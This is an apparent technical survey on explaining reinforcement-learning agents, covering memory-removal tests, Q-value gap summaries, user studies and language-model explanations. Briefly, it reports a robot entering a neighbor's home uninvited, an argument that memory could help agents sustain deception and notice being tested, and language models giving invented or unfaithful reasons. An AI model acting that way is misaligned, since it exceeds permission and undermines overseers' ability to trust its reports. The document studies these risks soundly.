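Removing a memory still provides a test, but a language model's output can vary from run to run, so a single comparison isn't enough. Suppose an agent deletes a temporary folder in 16 of 20 runs with a certain memory and in 9 of 20 without it. The difference is 35 percentage points with a standard error of about 14, which is fairly good evidence that the memory made the agent more likely to delete the folder. The test doesn't show how the model used the memory, or why it deleted the folder in nine runs without it.

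Memory is only one possible influence on such an agent. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) explains an agent's behavior by ranking its possible causes, which include user messages, tool results, system instructions and memories. A retrieval log records only the memories, so it can make memory look more important than it was.

### Keeping the memory open to inspection

An agent that acts on its memories can also surprise people. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) describes a household robot that sees its owner borrow sugar from the neighbor's apartment. When someone later asks it to bake cookies, the robot goes into the neighbor's apartment by itself, because it didn't understand that the owner had asked for permission.

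DeChant argues that episodic memory could make an agent's behavior harder to predict, help it keep up a complicated deception, preserve information that users want forgotten, and help it recognize when people are testing it. But he also argues that explaining why an agent did something requires an accurate record of what it did. The record should cover the agent's perceptions and internal states, such as its goals, as well as its actions.

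He proposes that people should be able to interpret an agent's memories, add or delete them, and detach them from the rest of the system, and that the agent should not be able to edit them. The memory-removal test depends on much the same conditions. If the memories are separate entries, someone can delete the sugar episode and check whether the robot still walks into the neighbor's apartment. If the experience has changed the weights of a neural network, there is no single entry to delete. And if the robot can rewrite its own memories, the deleted episode may no longer describe what happened.

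## Using counts and value gaps to find the decisions that matter

Most of the methods so far explain a decision someone has already chosen, but an agent can make too many decisions for anyone to review. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that made about 576,000 moves in 2,000 test games of Frogger. Watching every move would take about 38 hours. Most of the summaries they showed people contained 84 moves, or about 20 seconds of play.

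Long recordings are also mostly dull. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car that spends an hour stuck in traffic. A viewer may give up before anything important happens, so a program has to choose what to show. Blakeman and Mareschal choose the moments in their lists by memory weight, which requires their kind of memory. Counts and Q-values are easier to get because a value-learning agent already has Q-values and can keep counts as it learns.

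### Familiar, consistent and predictable

Sequeira and Gervasio use the term "interestingness elements" for properties that may make a situation worth showing. Several are based on three counts: how many times the agent visited a state, n(s); how many times it took an action in that state, n(s, a), which is T_t in the counting method; and how many times that action then led to a particular next state, n(s, a, s′).

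The first count is the number of times the agent has visited a state, which measures how familiar the state is. In Frogger, Sequeira and Gervasio called a state frequent if the agent had visited it at least 15,000 times and infrequent if it had visited it at most 150 times. A low count may mean that the agent never explored the state properly, or that it had a disastrous outcome there early on and has avoided it since.

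The action counts, n(s, a), show how consistently the agent acts in a state. The measure is the entropy of the action shares, divided by its largest possible value:

evenness = −Σ p_i ln p_i / ln N

p_i is the share of visits in which the agent took action i, and N is the number of actions. The result is 0 if the agent always did the same thing and 1 if it used every action equally often.

| Action counts | Entropy | Evenness |
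|---|---|---|
| 90, 5, 5 | 0.9 × 0.105 + 2 × 0.05 × 2.996 = 0.394 | 0.394 / 1.099 = 0.36 |
| 34, 33, 33 | 0.34 × 1.079 + 2 × 0.33 × 1.109 = 1.0985 | 0.9999 |

Sequeira and Gervasio counted behavior as certain at 0.1 or below and uncertain at 0.85 or above. With three actions, an agent that takes the same action 90% of the time is neither certain nor uncertain, and it would have to do so about 98% of the time to count as certain.

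The counts cover the 2,000 training games as well as the 2,000 test games, so exploration during training can make an agent look inconsistent even after it has settled on one action. Suppose an agent tried three actions 100 times each and then took the first one on all of its next 300 visits. The counts are 400, 100 and 100, and the evenness is 0.79, although the agent now always takes the same action. Small counts cause the opposite error, because a state with a single visit gets an evenness of 0, the same as perfect consistency.

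The same formula applied to n(s, a, s′) measures how predictable the next state is. If a door in the six rooms works 90% of the time and each of the other two outcomes occurs 5% of the time, its evenness is also 0.36.

### Best and worst situations

Other elements combine the counts with V(s), the largest Q-value in a state. A state is a local maximum if its value is at least as high as that of every next state the agent has observed after it, and a local minimum if its value is at least as low.

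A state where V is at a minimum needn't be dangerous. For a perfect robot in the six rooms, V is 0.81 in room 0, 0.9 in the next room and 1 in the last room before the table. Room 0 is a minimum only because it is furthest from the reward. Sequeira and Gervasio's best Frogger agent had minima at the starting positions and in the bottom corners. Its maxima were on logs facing a lilypad, where a frog scores.

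They also look for sudden changes, meaning states where the same action can lead to something much better or much worse. Their program takes the absolute change in value for each observed next state and calculates the variance of those changes. As printed, the formula can miss these states. If an action in a state worth 5 leads to states worth 8 and 2, both absolute changes are 3 and the variance is zero. Keeping the signs would give changes of +3 and −3, with a variance of 9. Their user study didn't include this element.

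### The gap between the best and worst action

Amir and Amir's score is simpler:

importance(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), over all actions a

A state is important if a wrong move there would make the agent lose a lot of future reward. Saulières traces this idea to Clouse (1996), and earlier researchers used it to decide when one agent should advise another.

In the six rooms after training, the score separates the two situations. In room 1, the Q-values reported earlier were 0.8166 for going right and 0.1202 for going left, which leaves the level. If the value of staying lies between them, the importance is 0.70. In room 0, Cruz and colleagues found that all three Q-values converged. With the illustrative values of 0.74, 0.74 and 0.66, the importance is only 0.08. A program with space for one clip would sensibly show the robot going right from room 1.

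Potential-based shaping doesn't affect the importance score, but the size of a penalty does. With a 1-point penalty for leaving the level, the earlier hand calculation gives Q-values of 0.70 and −0.83 in room 1, and the score rises to 1.53.

To build a summary, Amir and Amir's program ran 50 simulated games and kept the five moments with the highest importance scores. Each clip had 40 states, including 10 after the important one, and the program skipped at least 50 states between clips. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new moment only with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps whichever scores higher. This prevents five nearly identical escapes from filling the summary.

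The clips show only what the agent did, so another method has to explain why. *Why?* (2021) describes a visual tool that uses an importance score to suggest states. The user can then ask "why" and "why not" questions about them.

### Choosing between Pac-Man players

Amir and Amir tested the summaries with three Ms. Pac-Man agents. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average, respectively. Participants saw clips of two agents at a time, without the scores, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned 10 cents for each correct choice.

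| Comparison | Participants | Odds ratio for a correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS against the first five clips | 40 | 12.09 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 40 | 2.38 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips, second experiment | 48 | 3.06 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips | 48 | 5.15 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against HIGHLIGHTS, two weakest agents only | 48 | 4.2 |

An odds ratio of 2.38 would raise a 60% success rate to about 78%. (The paper gives p = 0.001 for this result, but the test statistic of 6.93 corresponds to about 0.008.) The comparison with random clips is fairer than the one with the first clips of a game, which were misleading. Amir and Amir suspect that the best agent looked reckless because it took more risks at the start.

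Participants' confidence did not reliably indicate their accuracy. When they compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games, HIGHLIGHTS made them more accurate than random clips did, but no more confident.

The study shows that people could pick the better player from a short summary. It didn't test whether they could predict or explain a move. *From Actions to Words* (2025) uses HIGHLIGHTS clips as the baseline in its user study of written summaries.

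### Judging three Frogger players

Sequeira and Gervasio wanted to know whether people could also recognize an agent's weaknesses. In Frogger, a frog has to cross a road and then jump across a river on logs. They trained three agents:

- The optimized agent sees cars at a moderate distance and reached level 4.6 on average.
- The high-vision agent sees cars from too far away, so it crosses the road too cautiously. It reached level 2.0.
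- The fear-water agent loses 10,000 points for dying in the river, so it avoids the logs and never got past level 1.

The study had 82 participants, and the analysis used answers from 77 of them. Each person saw six of the 11 types of summary, and every summary had clips of all three agents. Participants rated whether each agent could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help.

The table shows how far these ratings were from the agents' real relative performance. A distance of 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the largest possible mismatch.

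| Clips shown | Can reach advanced levels | Needs help |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent states | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent states | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half frequent, half infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Maxima | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Minima | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Half maxima, half minima | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Consistent actions | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Inconsistent actions | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Half consistent, half inconsistent | 0.23 | 0.06 |
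| One clip of each of the six types | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One sequence from a minimum to a maximum | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that showing only good or only bad moments can mislead people. The results for minima support this well. The evidence on good moments is less clear, since clips of consistent actions alone did about as well as the best mixtures, though they made the high-vision agent look better than it was. On a separate measure of how well people judged that agent's level, the distance was 0.91 with consistent actions and 0.95 with maxima, but only 0.48 with minima. Showing one clip of everything worked badly and left people least confident.

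The results for the fear-water agent are hard to trust. Participants marked the regions where each agent needed practice, and the "correct" answer depended on where the agent died. This agent never died in the river because it never jumped in. Its real weakness was the logs, so participants who noticed this moved the group's answer away from the "correct" one.

### One absurd action can set the score

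A large gap between the best and worst action may come from a single move that no trained agent would consider. Amir and Amir warn about this for tasks with many actions. Suppose a car has four actions in each of three situations:

| Situation | Q-values | Best − worst | Best − second-best | Best − average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road beside a wall | 10, 9.9, 9.8, −90 | 100 | 0.1 | 25.1 |
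| Junction | 10, 4, 3, 2 | 8 | 6 | 5.3 |
| Narrow bridge | 10, 10, −90, −90 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

The original score ranks the straight road far above the junction only because the car could drive into the wall. *I Don't Think So* (2021) and *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) instead use the gap between the best and second-best actions, which ranks the junction first. But this score gives the narrow bridge 0, although half the actions there are disastrous. It also gives 0 whenever two buttons do the same thing and are the best choice. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) describes a third version, the best value minus the average, which still ranks the straight road above the junction.

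I'd use the gap in Q-value between the best and second-best actions to find moments for contrastive questions, because the second-best action is usually a more natural alternative to ask about than the worst one, such as driving into a wall. The worst action matters more for checking whether an agent is safe.

All three scores also tend to be higher for decisions just before a reward. If a move decides between a success worth 1 and a failure worth 0, and γ is 0.9, its gap is 1 when the reward follows immediately but only 0.12 when it comes 20 moves later. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that high-scoring Pac-Man states had Pac-Man right next to food or close to a ghost. A wrong turn that trapped him much earlier could easily score too low to appear.

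### Wrong values in rare states

The original score depends on the smallest Q-value, which usually belongs to the action the agent has tried least. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) describes an extreme case where an agent lets an expert make the move whenever the expert's action has a higher estimated value than its own. In those states the agent collects no new data about its own action, so that action's estimated value depends on old data and the network's extrapolation from other states.

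Picking the highest scores makes such errors worse. Suppose 10,000 states all have a true gap of 1, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The largest estimated gap will be about 1.8. The program will show the state with that estimate first, even though its true gap is the same as every other state's.

As with success rates, the program can use action counts as a simple safeguard by setting a minimum count and ignoring a value gap if the agent has tried either the best or the worst action less often. With a simulator, it can also force the agent to take the worst action and check whether the result is as bad as estimated.

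### Large gaps or varied actions

Some newer methods look for states where the agent's actions vary. *CARL* (2025) finds that critical states have higher action entropy, and concentrates training on them. *DiVeR* (2026) samples several possible movements from a robot's policy and measures how much the movements' internal representations differ. The representations are similar while the arm moves through open space and differ more just before it grasps an object. Both papers use these signals to improve agents rather than to explain them.

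In the six rooms, action entropy would select room 0, where the choice hardly matters, while the value gap selects room 1. With the same illustrative values, the evenness of the softmax robot's actions is 0.99 in room 0. In room 1 it is about 0.73, if staying there is worth 0.9 times as much as going right.

For a softmax agent with accurate Q-values, varied actions mean that the options are about equally good. But a robot about to grasp a cup may vary its actions because its policy doesn't distinguish good grips from bad ones, and then the choice matters a lot. Action counts and value gaps are most useful together. When a state has varied actions and a large value gap, the agent often takes an action with a much lower Q-value than the best one.

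Researchers don't always make clear whether high or low entropy raises a state's score. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* says it scores states by negative entropy, which favors consistent behavior, but prints the formula for ordinary entropy, which favors varied behavior.

### Failures without a dramatic moment

An agent can fail through many small losses. The high-vision Frogger agent lost 3,027 of its 4,326 lives, or 70%, by running out of moves. Each delay probably reduced the expected return only slightly, so a value-gap summary could show the frog dodging cars skillfully and omit its most common failure. Sequeira and Gervasio's measure of where an agent needs practice also omits these lost lives.

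Selecting whole runs can also hide failures. *Know your Trajectory* scores runs from all stages of training by multiplying the value gap in each state by a measure of closeness to the goal, then averaging the result over the run. In Lunar Lander, the five top runs had an average reward of 207 and lasted 319 steps. Ranking by the value gap alone picked runs with an average reward of 117 that all hit the limit of 1,000 steps, perhaps because one bad burst can crash a hovering lander at any moment. The new score is better at finding successful landings, but sorting the runs by total reward would find them more directly. Viewers also can't learn how the agent fails from a summary made only of successes.

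Written summaries can also lose rare events. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) groups similar states and keeps the most common descriptions in each group until they cover a chosen share of the states. Suppose 100 states have three descriptions, with counts of 60, 30 and 10, and the threshold is 80%. The program keeps the first two and drops the third, even if only the third mentions a trap. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead selects concepts by whether they separate states with different Q-values, so "next to a trap" would qualify even if it rarely applied.

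The viewer's existing beliefs also matter, but neither entropy nor value gaps take them into account, as a paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) points out. Someone who assumes that the robot avoids exits will learn little from watching it do so in room 1.

In Amir and Amir's second experiment, participants often recognized the weakest Pac-Man agent because its more varied summary included a clip in which a ghost caught it. This suggests that showing ordinary failures can be useful. A program could include a few clips of failed episodes and random moments in each summary, and show beside every clip how often the agent meets a similar situation. Viewers would then be less likely to mistake a rare escape for the agent's normal play.

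## Putting the numbers into sentences, and how people judge them

Once a program has picked a decision to explain and found the relevant numbers, it has to turn them into an answer. The simplest way is to use a template, a fixed sentence with gaps for the action, the number and the goal. Saulières describes a 2016 method that fills templates from a robot's model of its task, so that the robot can justify an action by its expected reward or by the chances of different outcomes.

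### Filling in a template

In *Explainable robotic systems*, Cruz and colleagues did not yet generate explanations automatically. They wrote examples of what a robot might say and left the automation for later. Those examples, and the sentences in their 2022 user study, mostly follow two patterns:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why did you do A? | I did A because it has a p% probability of reaching the goal. |
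| Why didn't you do B? | I did not do B because it has a q% probability of reaching the goal, while A has p%. |

The program can look up both percentages, whichever method produced them. The designer writes the phrase for the goal, such as "reaching the table," once per task.

The first template's weakness is that it accepts any number, so the same probability can be given as a reason for or against an action. In the user study, a simulated robot in room 0 explains that it moved right because this has an 89.7% probability of reaching the table. Later, a real robot in the same position explains that it did *not* move right because this has an 89.7% probability, while moving left has 95.8%.

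The robot arm's explanations have a similar problem. In one answer, it moved right from its starting position because this gave it a 55.1% chance of completing the task. In another, it grabbed an object from the same position because this gave it a 60.8% chance. The 55.1% can't explain why the arm preferred moving right, since grabbing had a better chance. If the arm was exploring, a true answer would be that grabbing had a better chance but it was trying something else. Before filling in the template, a program could check whether another action scores higher and, if so, use a different sentence.

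### A study with 228 people

Cruz and colleagues tested the two templates on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They recruited 228 workers with good records and paid each one $2.50. The survey should have taken about twelve minutes, so they excluded the roughly 20% who finished in less than five, which left 183 people.

All participants saw the same four scenarios in the same order: a robot on a square island, the simulated robot in the six rooms, the arm that sorts objects, and videos of a real Nao robot doing the room task. Each scenario had two situations, one with a "why" question and one with a "why not" question. For each situation, the survey randomly showed either the Q-value or the probability version of the answer. Participants rated the answer's usefulness from 0 (not at all useful) to 10 (extremely useful).

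Participants also rated their own expertise in machine learning from 0 to 10. Cruz and colleagues counted the 84 people who chose 0 to 2 as non-experts and the 22 who chose 8 to 10 as experts. The table gives the mean ratings, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Group and type of answer | Q-value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, all answers | 1.94 (2.49) | 7.56 (2.80) |
| Non-experts, standalone | 1.38 (2.15) | 7.25 (2.93) |
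| Non-experts, contrastive | 2.50 (2.68) | 7.88 (2.63) |
| Experts, all answers | 7.33 (2.06) | 8.36 (1.18) |
| Experts, standalone | 7.41 (2.06) | 8.58 (1.16) |
| Experts, contrastive | 7.26 (2.08) | 8.15 (1.17) |

Non-experts rated the probability answers 5.6 points higher, which is a huge difference on this scale. Experts rated them about one point higher, but this result depends on only 22 people. (The paper says at one point that experts preferred standalone technical answers, which its own averages contradict.)

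For each of the eight situations, Cruz and colleagues tested whether the average rating of each wording differed from 5, the middle of the scale. All 16 tests were significant, with p-values below 0.006. They didn't test the two wordings against each other, but every Q-value answer averaged below 5 and every probability answer above it, so the preference for probabilities is clear.

The claim that probability ratings vary less than Q-value ratings holds for the middle half of the ratings from all 183 people, and for the experts, whose variance was 1.4 for probabilities and 4.2 for Q-values. It does not hold for non-experts, whose variance was 7.8 for probabilities and 6.2 for Q-values. Q-value ratings in the full group probably vary widely largely because people who know what a Q-value is disagree with people who don't.

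The advantage of contrastive answers for non-experts is also uncertain, because the two types of answer explained different actions. In the six rooms, for example, the contrastive answer compared a 0% chance with a 100% chance, which is about as clear as a comparison can be. The test statistics for probability answers were higher for the contrastive version in three scenarios, but for the robot arm the standalone answer scored 9.5 and the contrastive one 4.8. These statistics depend on the spread of the ratings as well as the average, but they suggest that the benefit of a contrast depends on the situation.

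### What the ratings measure

In the study, wording affected how people rated two answers that gave equal numbers. When the Nao robot is one move from the table, it says either "I moved straight because it has a Q-value of 1" or that it moved straight because doing so has a 100% probability of reaching the table. People rated the first answer below the middle of the scale and the second above it.

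The second answer has a familiar unit, but it also mentions the table, and none of the Q-value answers mentions a goal. Bare Q-values are therefore a weak baseline, and the study can't separate the benefit of a probability from the benefit of hearing what the robot is trying to do. An answer with no number, such as "I moved straight because the table is in the next room", might have scored just as well.

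High ratings also don't show that the percentages were right. As explained earlier, the 89.7% is a converted score that mostly measures distance, and nobody compared the arm's percentages with how often it sorted all the objects. Participants couldn't check the percentages, so they would presumably have rated the answer about as highly if the robot had said 80% or 97%.

Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that usefulness is hard to judge for people who watch a robot but don't work with it. They plan to test comprehension and trust in later studies. Researchers often test comprehension by asking people to predict what the agent will do. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines this task as choosing the agent's action from the possible ones, given the state and an explanation. It points out that the explanation then can't mention the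 action.

The templates always mention the robot's action, so a prediction test would have to ask what the robot does somewhere else. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tests "why not" answers in this way. Participants saw a map on which a team of search-and-rescue agents failed at a task, with an explanation of the conditions that weren't met, and then answered prediction questions about a second map. The explanations, which contained conditions that also applied to the new map, improved their answers. "Right has an 89.7% probability" contains nothing that someone could apply to another room, so it might do little better than a Q-value on such a test.

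*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared Q-values with explanations that mentioned the objects and rewards influencing the agent. When participants explained the agent's behavior, 71% of those who got these explanations used the information in them, but only 28% of those who saw Q-values used the Q-values. The rest of the Q-value group relied heavily on what they had already seen the agent do.

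### Predicting and describing a game player

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested understanding more directly. The researchers brought 124 people into a lab for two hours. None were computer science students or had taken an AI course. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects each turn. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends.

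One of the four groups saw only the game. A second also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that most affect the agent's values. A third saw reward bars, which show the Q-value of each action split into six types of reward. The fourth saw both the maps and the bars.

At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw its choice and the explanation for their group. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions against a list of points, including that the agent tries to maximize its score.

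The group with both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the group with neither (p = 0.005). People who saw reward bars, with or without maps, did better than people who didn't (p = 0.012). The effect of saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086). The two explanations also drew attention to different things:

| What people noticed | Number of people | How many had the relevant explanation |
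|---|---|---|
| The agent maximizes its score | 46 | 36 saw reward bars |
| It considers future score | 13 | 9 saw reward bars |
| It is too worried about penalties | 8 | 8 saw reward bars |
| It acts differently when close to dying | 15 | 10 saw saliency maps |

About half of all participants saw each type of explanation, so 9 of 13 and 10 of 15 could easily be due to chance. The other two results are stronger, but the tutorial may have contributed to the first of them. It described the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, so anyone who repeated that description would already have part of the right answer.

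The third result concerns a fault in the agent. Many of its values for attacking enemies even included large penalties for hitting friends. The agent had learned with SARSA while exploring, so its values allowed for random attacks on friends that it no longer made. Eight people without AI training spotted this fault from the bars, but a single percentage for each action would have hidden it.

The predictions were less encouraging, as no group improved over the 14 decisions and the best explanation depended on the situation. In four situations, at least 75% of the people with no explanation predicted correctly, which left little room for explanations to help. In at least three others, where the agent's choice was counterintuitive, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. In three more, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best.

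Anderson and colleagues attribute this last result to overload. People given both explanations tried to take everything into account, while people given none used simple rules, such as assuming that the agent attacks the weakest enemy. Having both explanations also slowed people by more than the sum of the delays from each one alone, and that group ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. The researchers suggest giving further explanation only when someone asks for it. A robot could give a short comparison first and the details on request.

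### Trust in a robot that has barely learned

Early in training, a robot may explain its actions poorly because it has too little experience. Cruz and colleagues warn that if the explanation sounds coherent, people may trust the robot without good reason and, in critical cases, put themselves in danger. If the explanation is obviously wrong, people may ignore the robot even after it has learned. The researchers don't test any remedy.

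The templates make this problem worse because they produce the same confident sentence for a new robot and an experienced one. Suppose three robots report how often the right door has led to the table. Each robot uses the door once per episode, and its policy does not change.

| Record | Percentage alone | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 successes in 2 tries | 100% | 16% to 100% |
| 14 successes in 20 tries | 70% | 46% to 88% |
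| 190 successes in 200 tries | 95% | 91% to 98% |

If the robots report only percentages, the one that has used the door twice sounds the most reliable. "It worked both times I tried it" is just as short and makes the lack of evidence obvious. An interval contains more information, but many listeners won't know what a 95% interval is. With the minimum count suggested earlier, the robot would say, "I have rarely tried this."

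A contrastive answer, which explains why the agent chose one action over another, needs a count for both actions. It also needs the age of the evidence, since the record for the rejected action may be out of date. For example, the agent might say of that action, "Left worked 4 times in 20, but I last tried it 200 episodes ago." A learned success probability or a converted score doesn't include a count, so the program would have to keep one separately.

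A study of these proposals should measure more than average trust. Singh and colleagues found that their generated pictures increased trust as well as understanding, although participants had watched the agent fail in all four scenarios. More trust in a failing agent is not obviously an improvement. A better test would show people a robot after 3 episodes and after 300, and ask each time whether they would let it carry something fragile. Good wording should make them more willing to rely on the trained robot and less willing to rely on the new one.

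### Using a language model to phrase the answer

Templates sound stiff and can't answer follow-up questions. Lu and colleagues therefore gave ChatGPT a description of their robot arm's cube-picking task and the arm's values, split into color and shape. When a user asked why the arm preferred a blue cube to a red one, ChatGPT answered that the blue cube's higher color value outweighed the red cube's higher shape value, which matches the numbers it received.

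The answer also shows that accurate phrasing can still mislead. Both objects are cubes, so the difference of 0.229 between their shape values is probably an error in what the arm learned, but a listener could reasonably conclude that the arm rates the red cube as a better cube. ChatGPT's answers also didn't point out the two wrong differences in its input, described in an earlier section. Lu and colleagues didn't test the answers on users.

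A larger risk is that the language model makes up a plausible reason. Saulières describes older work that came close to doing this by design, in which people wrote explanations for an agent's actions and a model learned to produce similar ones. Such a model learns how people would explain an action, which may not match the values that led the agent to choose it.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, measured how often this goes wrong. They trained a decision tree to imitate the agent, then gave a language model the rules that the tree followed to reach the action, rather than Q-values. In one test, an agent explored a building before clearing any rubble. Some of its moves would also have made sense for an agent that cleared rubble as soon as it found any.

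Without the rules, GPT-4 interpreted the agent's actions as clearing rubble, and it identified the real strategy in none of 20 such cases. It did no better with a sample of the agent's past moves. With the rules, it identified the strategy in 90% of cases but the agent's specific goal in only 35%. Newer models may do better, but no model can determine the agent's reason from input that fits two different ones.

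Zhang and colleagues then asked 29 people to predict the agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. With explanations based on the rules, the odds of a correct prediction were about 4 times as high as with no explanation, and 18 times as high as with a plain template that listed the same rules. This is good evidence that fluent phrasing can help people use information that a template presents badly. Explanations by a human expert were not significantly better for prediction.

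The odds were also 14 times as high as with explanations based on past moves. Together, the figures suggest that the past-move explanations left people worse off than no explanation. Yet when people compared the two kinds side by side, they showed no significant preference. In interviews, some said that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but could fit a different one, and still rated it just as highly or higher. This is the strongest reason to be cautious about the 2022 ratings, because people can find an explanation helpful even when it makes their predictions worse.

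Participants also marked any statements they thought were false. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably detect invented content, because the marks weren't significantly related to the real errors. But the estimate is very imprecise, with an odds ratio of 1.62 and a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 10, so people could still be fairly good at it. It would still be unwise to depend on listeners to catch the errors.

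A program can catch some errors in a generated answer by comparing every number with the stored values and rejecting the answer if it names the wrong action as better. Invented reasons that contain no numbers are harder to detect. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) compares the factors language models mention when explaining their answers with the factors that change those answers when altered in the input. Some explanations didn't mention social bias that had influenced the answer.

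A similar test would work for a model that puts Q-values into sentences. The program could swap the color and shape values in the input and ask the same question again. If the explanation still gives color as the reason, it probably isn't based on the values.

Even an accurate answer may not help people more than a template does. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) has a suitable design for testing this, although it concerns planning software, not reinforcement learning. It randomly assigned 131 people to one of two versions of an explanation system, one using a language model, and paid them a bonus of up to £5 based on the quality of the plan they achieved. In a study of a robot's explanations, the bonus could depend on how well people predict the robot's moves or decide when to rely on it.

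## What the explanation shows about the policy and what it leaves out

A program can check that an answer repeats the stored numbers correctly, but the answer is unfaithful if those numbers did not influence the choice. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents a model's behavior for a particular input. For an agent that picks actions, a faithful explanation reports what produced the choice.

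### Which number made the choice

Suppose the six-room robot has these Q-values and uses the softmax rule with a temperature of 0.25:

| Action | Q-value | exp(Q / 0.25) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.70 | 16.4 | 38% |
| Left | 0.66 | 14.0 | 33% |
| Stay | 0.63 | 12.4 | 29% |

A robot that ignored its values and picked at random would go right 33% of the time. The Q-values raise this by only five percentage points, so the choice is still mostly random. A faithful answer is that the robot slightly preferred going right but could easily have done something else. A greedy robot with the same values would always go right, and "right had the highest Q-value" would fully explain its choice. The program therefore needs the choice rule as well as the values to explain an action.

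The sample answer from Cruz and colleagues is that the robot went right because this had the highest probability of success. Going right may have had the highest probability, but the robot did not choose it for that reason, since the softmax formula contains no success probability. The answer is a justification made after the fact, though it may still help someone decide whether going right was sensible.

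We can separate the two claims by changing the stored numbers, much as we can test an explanation that cites a memory by deleting that memory. Setting every learned success probability to zero doesn't change the robot's choices, but raising the Q-value for staying from 0.63 to 0.70 makes the robot stay 35% of the time instead of 29%.

The difference matters most when the chance of success and the value rank actions differently. For example, staying in room 0 lowers the value but not the chance of success. The two measures can even rank actions in opposite orders. Suppose a robot earns 1 for reaching the table and nothing for failing, and γ is 0.9.

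| Route | Moves | Chance of success | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and risky | 2 | 60% | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 |
| Long and safe | 10 | 100% | 0.9⁹ = 0.39 |

A greedy robot takes the short route. If it explains this with success probabilities, it can only say that it preferred a 60% chance of success to a certainty. It chose the short route because of the discount, which over eight extra moves reduces the value of the reward as much as a 57% risk of failure would. If failing on the second move carried a 1-point penalty, the short route would be worth 0.9 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.18, and the robot would take the long route even though neither chance of success had changed.

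### Agents whose values do not pick the action

Many agents don't choose by Q-value at all. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) describes the standard alternative, the actor-critic agent, in which an actor chooses the actions and a critic estimates their long-term consequences. The actor is usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each action. In training, the critic's estimates determine how the actor changes:

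change in the actor ∝ A(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s), where A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

π(a | s) is the probability that the actor assigns to action a in state s, and V(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policy. The advantage A(s, a) measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. Training makes the action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Deleting the critic after training would not change how the agent acts.

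A statement about the critic's values can therefore explain, at best, how the agent came to prefer an action. It may not explain even that, because the critic may have changed since it shaped the actor. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) points out that the critic's target drifts as the actor changes. For example, the critic might now value going left at 0.8 and right at 0.6 while the actor still goes right 90% of the time, because earlier estimates favored right and each update changes the actor only a little.

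The actor's updates may not strictly maximize the return that the critic estimates, because the two often handle discounting differently. In theory, the actor's update for a move at time t includes an extra factor of γᵗ. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, note that practitioners usually omit this factor but still discount the critic.

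Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a more striking difference between the actor and the critic in CoinRun, a platform game. During training, the coin was always beside a wall at the right end of the level. The actor learned to move right and the critic learned to assign a high value to reaching the wall, both of which led to the coin in those levels. In a level with a wall partway along, someone reading the critic's values would expect the agent to head for that wall, but the actor would carry on past it.

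Critics can also be inaccurate. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, found that learned value estimators failed to fit the true value function. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, studied language models that learn to solve math problems with PPO, a common actor-critic method. The critic estimates the expected reward from each point in a solution, which here mostly reflects the chance of a correct answer. They checked these estimates by completing the solution many times from the same point, and found that the critic barely beat chance at ranking alternative next steps. Training with this critic still improved the models, so a critic can help a model learn even when its estimates are almost useless for explaining why the model chose one step over another.

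Some newer methods, such as GRPO and RLOO, have no critic. They compare the reward for each answer with the average reward for a group of answers to the same question, so the trained agent has no value estimate to use in an explanation.

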